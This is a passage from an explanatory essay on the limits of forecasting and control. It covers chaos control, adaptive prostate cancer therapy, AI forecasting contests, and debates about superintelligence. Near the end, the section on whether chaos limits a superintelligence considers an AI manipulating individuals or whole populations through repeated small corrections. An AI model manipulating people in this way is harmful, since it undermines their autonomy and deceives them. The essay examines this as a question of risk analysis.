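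In a fairer test, researchers would use the same people, questions and scoring method to predict a group's average answer, each person's usual answer and each person's answer on a particular day. They would also ask each question several times to work out the highest accuracy each prediction could reach.

### When people learn of the forecast

Asking someone about their mood several times a day can change it. Helmich and colleagues report that regular ratings can make people more self-aware and give them a sense of control. Some people also gradually use a narrower range of the rating scale, which can hide the rise in variance that researchers are looking for.

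A warning could change much more. Most of the hit rates above come from data that researchers analysed afterwards, so patients could not act on an alarm. Suppose 100 people would relapse without help, and an alarm reaches 68 of them in time. If treatment then prevents half of those 68 relapses, 66 people still relapse, including 34 who had an alarm. The measured hit rate falls from 68 to 52 percent, and the 34 people who avoided a relapse because of the alarm count as false alarms.

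As with the election poll, a forecaster could allow for this only if she knew how each patient reacts to a warning. Some might become anxious and sleep badly, which could make a relapse more likely. To find out whether the alarms help, researchers would have to give them to some patients at random and compare relapse rates between the groups.

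## Trials that steer a system without forecasting it in detail

People can sometimes control a system that they cannot forecast far ahead. Someone balancing a broom upright on one hand doesn't know which way it will lean a minute from now, but they only need to see which way it is leaning now and move their hand in that direction before it falls. Similarly, doctors who watch for signs of a relapse hope to prevent it without knowing how the patient will feel next year.

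Errors grow until they ruin a long forecast, but each new measurement of the system replaces the accumulated error with a small one. Someone steering the system therefore only needs a forecast that lasts until the next correction. Physicists have used this approach to hold chaotic systems steady in the laboratory, and oncologists are testing a similar idea on prostate cancer.

### Holding a chaotic system steady

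In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaos with very small adjustments. Their method works on the logistic map, the equation from the fish pond:

next x = r × x × (1 − x).

*Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) applies the method at r = 3.9, where the map is chaotic. A system that starts exactly at the map's fixed point, x = 2.9/3.9 (about 0.744), stays there. But the map's slope at that point is −1.9, so a small deviation grows 1.9-fold and switches sides at each step.

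Suppose that an experimenter can change r slightly at each step. Near the fixed point,

next deviation ≈ −1.9 × deviation + 0.191 × change in r,

where 0.191 is the value of x(1 − x) at the fixed point. To make the next deviation zero, the experimenter changes r by 1.9/0.191, or about 10, times the present deviation. If x is 0.005 too high, she raises r by about 0.05.

| Step | Deviation if r stays at 3.9 | Deviation with control | r that the experimenter sets |
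| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.950 |
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.0002 | 3.898 |
| 2 | 0.018 | −0.0000004 | 3.900 |
| 3 | −0.035 | About 0 | 3.900 |
| 4 | 0.062 | About 0 | 3.900 |
| 5 | −0.133 | About 0 | 3.900 |

If x is too far from the fixed point for a small correction to work, the experimenter leaves r alone and waits, because a chaotic system eventually comes close to every state in its usual range. At r = 4, where the frequency can be calculated exactly, x comes within 0.005 of the fixed point about once every 136 steps on average. If the corrections could be only a tenth as large, the average wait would be about ten times as long.

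Control also works with imperfect measurements. If each reading is off by 0.0001, the correction is slightly off too, but x stays within about 0.0002 of the fixed point as long as the control continues. In a forecast without new measurements, the same error would grow about 600-fold in ten steps near the fixed point.

Chaos makes this kind of control easier. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, explain that a chaotic system contains a practically endless number of unstable cycles, and an experimenter can choose one and hold the system on it. They held the logistic map, with its parameter r near 3.8, on cycles of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each, changing r by at most about a tenth of a percent. By contrast, *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) points out that if a system already has a stable cycle, small adjustments can only alter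 that cycle slightly.

The same review lists laboratory systems in which the method worked, including a ribbon that bends in a magnetic field, an electrical circuit with a diode, a laser, a loop of fluid driven by heat, and the Belousov-Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that oscillates. Dubé and Després also mention early experiments on irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but they report that scepticism has replaced the early euphoria about using the method in biology, because living systems are noisy and may not be chaotic in the strict sense.

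### What control needs, and why the weather lacks it

The experimenter needs a strong enough lever. If she can change r by at most 0.05, she cannot cancel a deviation of more than about 0.005. She also has to measure often enough to catch errors before they grow too large to cancel. If her readings are off by 0.0005, she can measure every third step, because the error grows to only about 0.003 in between. If she measures every fourth step, the error can reach 0.0065, and she may lose control. Finally, she has to know which way the lever works. If she lowers r when she should raise it, a deviation of 0.005 becomes 0.019 at the next step, twice as large as if she had done nothing.

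The mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of computer weather forecasting, hoped that people would one day control the weather. Dubé and Després quote his motto from around 1950, which ends "All unstable processes, we shall control". The physicist Freeman Dyson objected in 1985 that chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable, because small disturbances only lead to other chaotic motions. Dubé and Després think the experiments of the 1990s proved von Neumann right. The experiments did so for ribbons and circuits, but Dyson still seems right about the weather.

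A meteorologist cannot wait for the atmosphere to come close to a chosen pattern, because that could take around 10^30 years. She also cannot measure fast enough to correct the smallest errors, which grew hundreds of times larger within hours in Selz and Craig's simulation.

She might try to steer a single storm instead. If differences double every day, a push three days ahead has to be an eighth as large as the change she wants, which is still enormous for a storm. A push ten days ahead could be a thousandth as large, but a ten-day forecast is barely accurate enough to show whether the push would move the storm away from a city or towards it.

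### Adaptive therapy for prostate cancer

Prostate cancer is a more promising candidate, because doctors have drugs that shrink it and a blood test that tracks it. The best-known attempt involves men whose cancer has spread and no longer responds to standard hormone treatment. Abiraterone blocks an enzyme that the cancer uses to make testosterone. Doctors normally give the drug daily until it stops working, which took a median of about 16.5 months according to *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017).

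Continuous treatment kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with no competitors. In adaptive therapy, doctors pause the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that these cells compete with the resistant ones for space and nutrients. The original model had three types of cell, but Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, reduced it to sensitive cells S and resistant cells R:

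dS/dt = g₁ × S × (1 − (S + R)/K)

dR/dt = g₂ × R × (1 − (R + aS)/10,000).

The constants g₁ and g₂ set how fast each type grows. K is the number of cells the body can support if all are sensitive, which is 10,000 without the drug and 1,000 with it, in arbitrary units. The number a measures how strongly a sensitive cell holds back resistant cells, compared with how strongly resistant cells hold back each other.

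Resistant cells die out whenever R + aS is above 10,000. With 100 resistant cells, this requires more than 4,950 sensitive cells if a is 2, and more than 1,650 if a is 6. On the drug, the number of sensitive cells falls towards 1,000 or fewer, and the resistant cells multiply in both cases.

Doctors cannot count the two types of cell in a patient, so they use PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the total amount of cancer. In the trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, doctors stopped abiraterone once a man's PSA had fallen by more than half and restarted it when his PSA returned to its original level. They repeated this cycle for as long as the drug worked. The researchers used the model to design this rule, but a doctor who follows it does not have to forecast when the cancer will become resistant.

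### The Moffitt pilot trial

The trial enrolled 17 men between 2015 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues compared them with 16 men who qualified for the trial but chose continuous treatment at the same hospital over the same period. In both groups, PSA had already fallen by more than half on abiraterone. The table shows the results up to January 2022.

| | Adaptive therapy | Continuous treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
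| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Patients still without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Patients still alive | 7 | 0 |
| Average dose, compared with continuous treatment | 54% | 100% |

These are large differences, but nobody assigned the men to the two groups at random. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised the first report, which covered only 11 adaptive patients. It omitted blood measurements that help to predict how long men survive on abiraterone, so the adaptive group might have been healthier from the start. It also compared its patients with 546 men from an earlier trial, which was unfair because the earlier trial had not selected men whose PSA had already fallen. Mistry concluded that patients should stay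 on continuous treatment until a randomised trial shows that adaptive therapy is better.

In *Response to Mistry*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) agreed that both comparison groups were imperfect and that selection might explain the advantage over the earlier trial. They published figures showing that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels, tumour grades and sites of spread. But the hospital had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase, one of the blood markers Mistry named, in the comparison group. Men who choose an experimental treatment with extra check-ups may also differ from other patients in ways that such figures don't show.

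The definition of progression also favoured adaptive therapy. If a man's cancer grew on scans during a break from abiraterone, he could restart the drug and stay in the trial, because only growth while he was taking the drug counted as progression. Men on continuous treatment had no breaks, so any growth counted. The definition does not affect the survival results, in which the adaptive group's death rate was an estimated 59 percent lower. However, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 to 80 percent, and differences between the patients in the two groups could account for some of the reduction.

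Zhang and colleagues then fitted their model to the patients' PSA records. Before the trial they had assumed that *a* was about 2, but the best fit was about 6. In simulations with that value, the treatment drove the resistant cells almost to extinction after three or four cycles and could in theory work forever. Most of the men relapsed anyway. The researchers blame slow measurement. Doctors checked PSA every four to six weeks but did scans only every 12 weeks, and they waited for a scan to confirm the response before pausing the drug. Some men were still taking it when their PSA was below a tenth of its original level, and by then few sensitive cells were left.

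This explanation fits the model and would also account for why earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment found little or no benefit. In one of them, men took the drugs for eight months before their first break. But Zhang and colleagues derived the explanation from the same records they used to fit the model, so only a new trial that pauses treatment sooner could test it.

It is also unclear how often a pause has the right effect. *Adaptive cancer therapy* explains that the strategy assumes resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones without the drug. Nobody has measured this difference directly for abiraterone. When Zhang and colleagues set a to 0.8 in their simulations, adaptive therapy failed. *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025) warns that a tumour left to regrow during a pause may gain mutations, spread to new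 places or cause severe symptoms.

### The randomised trials

The Moffitt researchers planned their own randomised trial but dropped it because doctors began giving abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease. They instead started another adaptive trial in men at that stage.

The main randomised test is now ANZadapt, which compares adaptive and continuous treatment with abiraterone or the similar drug enzalutamide. BiotechHunter's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 168 participants, about five times as many as the Moffitt comparison had. The trial began in November 2022 and should have its main results after November 2027. ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, the sponsor's page, lists the trial as in follow-up and gives no results yet.

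Soboleva and colleagues also list adaptive trials for ovarian cancer, two skin cancers (melanoma and basal cell carcinoma), and rhabdomyosarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue. Most cancers have no blood test as convenient as PSA, and doctors often scan them only every three months. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026) suggest in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* that tests for tumour DNA in the blood could allow more frequent measurements.

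### When is a long forecast worth having?

The economist Kenneth Arrow worked as a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their forecasts for the following month were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied how much planners really need long forecasts in a 2021 article, *Prediction*, which shares its title with the 2010 work on coarse-graining. They imagine a planner who chooses a number X in every period, such as a factory's output. The best choice, θ, keeps changing, and her loss in each period is

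½(X − θ)² + ½α × (change in X)².

The first term is the cost of a poor choice, and the second is the cost of changing that choice. The second cost is proportional to the square of the change, so raising output by 10 units at once costs 50α, while raising it by one unit in each of ten periods costs 5α in total. Early warning is therefore valuable, which seems to favour long forecasts.

Millner and Heyen gave the planner a fixed amount of forecast precision and calculated how she should divide it between the near and the distant future. In their main examples, she put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into anything beyond ten, even when adjustment was very expensive. She receives new forecasts every period, so a poor forecast of period 20 does little harm if she will have a good one by period 17 and can still adjust. When they ignored this updating, the distant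 future often looked more important, because it is more uncertain.

The result depends on being able to adjust. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who cannot change their crops if the weather turns bad a couple of months after planting. A one-off decision like this needs a forecast that reaches the harvest. *Prediction* also assumes that the planner cannot affect the conditions she is forecasting, and therefore presents its analysis as better suited to a town adapting to climate change than to a world deciding how much to emit.

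Cancer doctors make both irreversible and reversible decisions. Removing a prostate is permanent, so a reliable forecast of how a small tumour would behave over the next ten years would be very useful before an operation. An oncologist who pauses abiraterone can restart it after the next blood test.

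## What the limits mean for more capable AI

A more capable AI could calculate faster than people and find patterns they have missed, but it would still have to work from imperfect measurements. How much better it could predict therefore depends partly on what it is predicting. The most direct evidence comes from scored forecasts of chaotic equations, where researchers know the right answer exactly, and of world events, where AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters.

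### Learning chaotic equations from data

Researchers often measure how long forecasts of chaotic systems last in Lyapunov times, each equal to 1/λ. A forecast that lasts n Lyapunov times must start with an error of at most about e^(−n) times the largest acceptable error.

In 2018 Jaideep Pathak, Edward Ott and colleagues forecast a simulated flame front for about eight Lyapunov times without using its equations. Their method, reservoir computing, feeds data into a large network with fixed random connections and fits only the weights that turn the network's signals into a forecast. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) counts this among the results that go well beyond the classical timescale for predicting chaos. The result is still consistent with the horizon formula. An error grows about 3,000-fold in eight Lyapunov times, so the network's initial error must have been about 1/3,000 of the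 tolerated error. A forecast of sixteen Lyapunov times would need an initial error of about one nine-millionth of the tolerated error.

A reservoir is trained on one system at a time, whereas Lai and colleagues wanted a model that could forecast a new system from a short record of its past. They started with 129 known chaotic systems, changed their parameters at random and joined them in pairs so that one drove the other. They trained Panda, a transformer, on the roughly 20,000 resulting systems that passed several tests for chaos. On 9,300 systems that were not in its training data, Panda made smaller errors than general-purpose forecasting models, including one about ten times its size. It also gave competitive forecasts of some real data, such as a worm's movements and the signals in electronic circuits.

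Training on artificial chaotic systems can also help a model forecast weather data. *ChaosNexus* (2025) reports that a model trained this way, with no samples from the weather records it was tested on, forecast them more accurately than models trained on up to 473,000 samples.

These models should be compared with a simple method that finds the stretch of past data most like the latest few points and copies what came next. *Context parroting* (2025) found that this method beat several general-purpose models on chaotic systems. Given 512 points from Lorenz's 1963 model, most of those models soon drifted towards the average. The exception, Chronos, did very well, but it did so by copying earlier data.

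Copying works much better for simple systems than for complicated ones. If a forecaster has N past states spread over a region with D dimensions, the closest match to the present state is typically about N^(−1/D) of the region's width away. By the horizon formula, the copied forecast then lasts roughly ln(N)/D Lyapunov times. D is about 2 for Lorenz's model because its two wings are almost flat.

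| Dimensions | Lyapunov times with 512 past states | Lyapunov times with 262,144 past states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With 512 times as much data, the length of the forecast only doubles, and in 20 dimensions copying is useless with either amount of data. A good score on three-variable systems is therefore weak evidence that a model could forecast something like the atmosphere.

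A model can also learn how a system behaves in the long run without being able to follow its path. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes DynaBase, a model with a single adjustable number. DynaBase closely reproduced all the Lyapunov exponents of a ten-variable version of the two-scale Lorenz system without being fitted to it. These exponents measure how fast small errors grow or shrink in each direction. The imitation is therefore realistic, but small errors in DynaBase's forecasts will grow about as fast as they do in the Lorenz system itself.

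These models are less accurate when a system is about to change its behaviour. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two of them, Panda and Chronos-2, on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda was accurate for several cycles and then failed, while Chronos-2 had limited accuracy even in the short term.

### AI forecasts of world events

AI systems also forecast elections, wars and economic figures. Most are language models inside a program that searches for news, breaks the question into parts and combines several answers.

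The forecasting website Metaculus runs regular contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and professional forecasters with strong records. It scores a team by the logarithm of the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it a probability of p and the bots gave it q, the bots score

100 × ln(q/p).

The table shows the bots' average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 50 percent.

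| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

In summer 2026, the ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93 percent of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately. Most bots were much worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

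AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning the summer cup, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). By 20 August a bot was leading, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close. (He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.)

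*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in a forecasting contest in September. No AI had won before, notes *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). But luck strongly affects the results of a contest with about fifty questions. Preseen's bot, for example, came third in the spring cup but was 40th partway through the summer one.

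ForecastBench, another long-running comparison, measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems performed statistically indistinguishably from superforecasters. But the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

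Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price gives a probability. Forecasters can see that price. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have done better by copying it, and that none demonstrably beat it. AI systems and superforecasters may therefore have similar scores partly because both stay close to the market price.

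Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about US interest rates when the market moved, and they turned out to be right. One example proves little, and Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its point about ForecastBench is still reasonable. The contests on Metaculus are better evidence that AI has caught up, because people and bots answered the same questions at the same time.

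### Will AI forecasters get much better than people?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think forecasting has high irreducible error and that skilled people are already close to the limit. In a passage Alexander quotes, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

The results so far fit Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, but they also fit the opposite view, since an AI that will soon be far ahead of people has to match them first. A tie doesn't show how much of the remaining error is irreducible, because people and AI read much the same news and may miss the same things, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did. Alexander expects two more years of results to be decisive. If AI keeps improving with the same public information, people cannot have been near the limit. If it stops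 improving, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan, although someone might still find a better method later.

AI forecasts are already much cheaper than human ones. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, while a human team might have taken weeks, and it gave a probability of 7 percent. A second AI gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, though their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

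Cheap forecasts would be most useful for choosing between policies, which requires answering conditional questions, the kind that ask what will happen if something else does. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at these questions. Experts told Alexander that AI has probably improved since then but is still behind the best people.

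Causal questions are harder still, because a condition and its outcome can share a cause. A government may lose an election because the economy is weak, and the economy may stay weak afterwards whoever wins. To study this, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with a real country. It is not yet clear how well skill at the game carries over to real policy.

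Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, so this case alone doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong. But Alexander says they have underestimated AI every year, which is much harder to explain by chance.

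### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger's pinball calculation suggested that even a superintelligence could not predict a game far ahead. Heninger and Johnson argue more broadly that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, however much intelligence and computing power it had.

1. Every forecaster starts with some error, however intelligent it is.
2. In a chaotic system this error grows exponentially, so a much smaller starting error extends the forecast only a little.
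3. Some tasks therefore have a low ceiling, meaning that even a superintelligence could not do them very well.
4. Parts of the human brain can behave chaotically, so predicting some human behaviour may be one of these tasks.
5. It is easier to manipulate someone, or to build a working copy of their brain, if their behaviour is predictable.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that manipulating people and emulating brains may be harder than many people assume. Brain emulation means simulating a particular brain on a computer. A programmer would normally replace each neuron with a simple model, but they argue that no simple model may be good enough if the neuron is chaotic. The programmer might then have to simulate its proteins, and perhaps even their atoms. They add that emulation puts an upper limit on how hard it is to build an AI with general human abilities, so if emulation is harder than expected,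 such an AI may be too.

The first three steps are sound for systems known to be chaotic. Critics object that the same argument would apply to people, who have built cities and travelled to the moon despite living in a world full of chaos, so chaos cannot prevent an intelligent being from achieving a great deal. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless. But Heninger and Johnson make the narrower claim that performance on some tasks has a low ceiling, and accept that AI could far surpass people at many others.

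A second objection is that nobody has shown how much predictable structure is left to find. A superintelligence would have little advantage if people had already found nearly all of it, but scientists keep finding more. Anyone who argues that almost none is left would also have to explain why human progress should soon stop. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed.

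Critics also point out that planners can often avoid or prepare for what they cannot predict. An expert pinball player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it, and an engineer who cannot forecast the weather in ten years can build a roof that withstands any likely storm. Frequent small corrections can even hold a chaotic system steady, as the control experiments showed.

This matters especially for manipulation. A manipulator who talks to someone every day and can adjust to each reply doesn't need to know what that person will think next month. Someone who wants to influence a large population needs to know even less about each person. If each reader of a message has an independent 3 percent chance of being persuaded, and a million people read it, it will persuade 30,000 of them, give or take a few hundred, even though the sender doesn't know which ones.

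The need for constant correction makes this kind of control fragile. A manipulator's influence may fade if it loses contact with its target, for example because she goes on a long trip without her phone. A friend who sees her every day may also undo what it has done. Heninger and Johnson are therefore probably right that precise, long-term control of one person would be difficult, but cruder manipulation could still work.

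Heninger and Johnson's point about brain emulation depends on the purpose of the copy. If it has to predict what a particular woman will think next Tuesday, chaos could be a serious obstacle. If it only has to think like her, it doesn't need to match her thoughts at every moment, just as a climate model can produce realistic storms without producing them on the right days. Heninger and Johnson agree that this kind of imitation is fairly easy for simple chaotic systems, but it becomes much harder if the system's long-run statistics also change unpredictably. Nobody knows whether the brain's do. AI systems have tied with the best human forecasters without copying anyone's brain, so the difficulty of emulation tells us little about how hard it is to build capable AI.

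### Can AI learn every pattern in nature?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was far more optimistic in his 2024 Nobel lecture. He conjectured that learning algorithms on ordinary computers can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. His main examples are the board game Go and protein folding. Both have far too many possibilities for a computer to check one by one, but neural networks learned which ones were worth considering. Hassabis suggests that natural systems have learnable structure because long processes such as evolution shaped them.

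At the opposite extreme, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that general AI is impossible. They think it would require a mathematical model of human intelligence, which comes from a complex system, the brain. In their view, nobody can model such systems well enough, because they are chaotic, change over time, depend on their surroundings and lack stable long-run statistics.

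The success of AI weather models supports Hassabis's claim, because they learned useful rules from only about 40 years of data. But how far the claim holds depends on what he means by a "pattern". There is plenty of evidence that AI can learn many systems' long-run statistics and short-term behaviour. If he also means a system's exact path far into the future, chaos rules that out in practice, and no general method can answer every question about a system like Moore's particle.

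AI has also failed to learn some things that look more like ordinary patterns. Wolfram's network did poorly on the complicated parts of a cellular automaton, and the models of gene activity that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested did no better than simple addition. These failures don't refute the conjecture, since a better algorithm or more data might succeed. But the conjecture's main weakness is that a supporter can blame any failure on poor data or say there was no pattern to find. To make it testable, someone would have to say in advance which patterns AI should be able to learn, and from how much data.

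Landgrebe and Smith are right that many complex systems are hard to predict in detail. Entries in the contests to predict people's lives scored low, and digital twins predicted individuals' answers poorly. But a model of a complex system can be useful without being complete. Climate scientists have projected global temperature well for decades, even though they cannot calculate every cloud.

The larger problem with their argument is the step from modelling the brain to building general AI. A machine doesn't have to predict a brain to do the same work, any more than a plane has to imitate a bird's muscles. In an earlier article, written before the summer contests ended, Alexander called forecasting a messy skill that draws on all our higher faculties, and AI now does it about as well as the best people. Even if these systems still lack human intelligence in the full sense, as Landgrebe and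 Smith could reply, their argument gives little reason to expect AI to fail at any particular task.

### How AI could improve prediction and control

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position between these two in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task when factors such as slow experiments, missing data or human institutions limit progress. Chaos is another limit, and he thinks even a very powerful AI could predict the motion of three bodies under one another's gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can. Yet he expects AI to make about a century's progress in biology within a decade or so, partly by designing better experiments.

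The horizon formula supports Amodei on chaos, because better knowledge of a chaotic system's state extends the forecast only logarithmically. Suppose that errors double every day, and that halving the starting error doubles the cost of the instruments. Each extra day of forecast then doubles the cost, and ten extra days multiply it by about 1,000. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts have improved at a roughly constant rate, and suspect that exponential growth in computing power has only just kept up with a problem that becomes exponentially harder. The butterfly effect makes the returns even smaller. Mathematics, by contrast, has no initial-condition error to grow, so chaos was no obstacle when Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

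Better data can help much more when the problem is a missing fact. In the Dutch contest to predict births, people's answers about whether they wanted children were more useful than government records on millions of residents. An AI that works out which question to ask could therefore improve a forecast more than one that only analyses existing answers.

AI can also find better abstract models. Centaur predicted people's choices better than nearly all the psychologists' models, and CORE then did better than Centaur, so the earlier models had evidently not captured all the regularity in those choices. Researchers cannot calculate how much more improvement is possible, because the best possible model is unknown. They can only keep trying new methods and see whether the errors continue to fall.

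Control may offer the largest gains where long forecasts are impossible. An AI system could watch thousands of patients or machines at once and respond to each new measurement within seconds. Researchers in the Moffitt trial blamed many of the relapses on slow measurement. If a sensor could track a man's cancer every day, even a simple program might pause the drug before it killed too many of the sensitive cells. The program would still need a drug that works and a reliable way to measure the cancer. Nobody has a comparable way to move a hurricane, and a more intelligent controller would have to invent one before its faster reactions could help.
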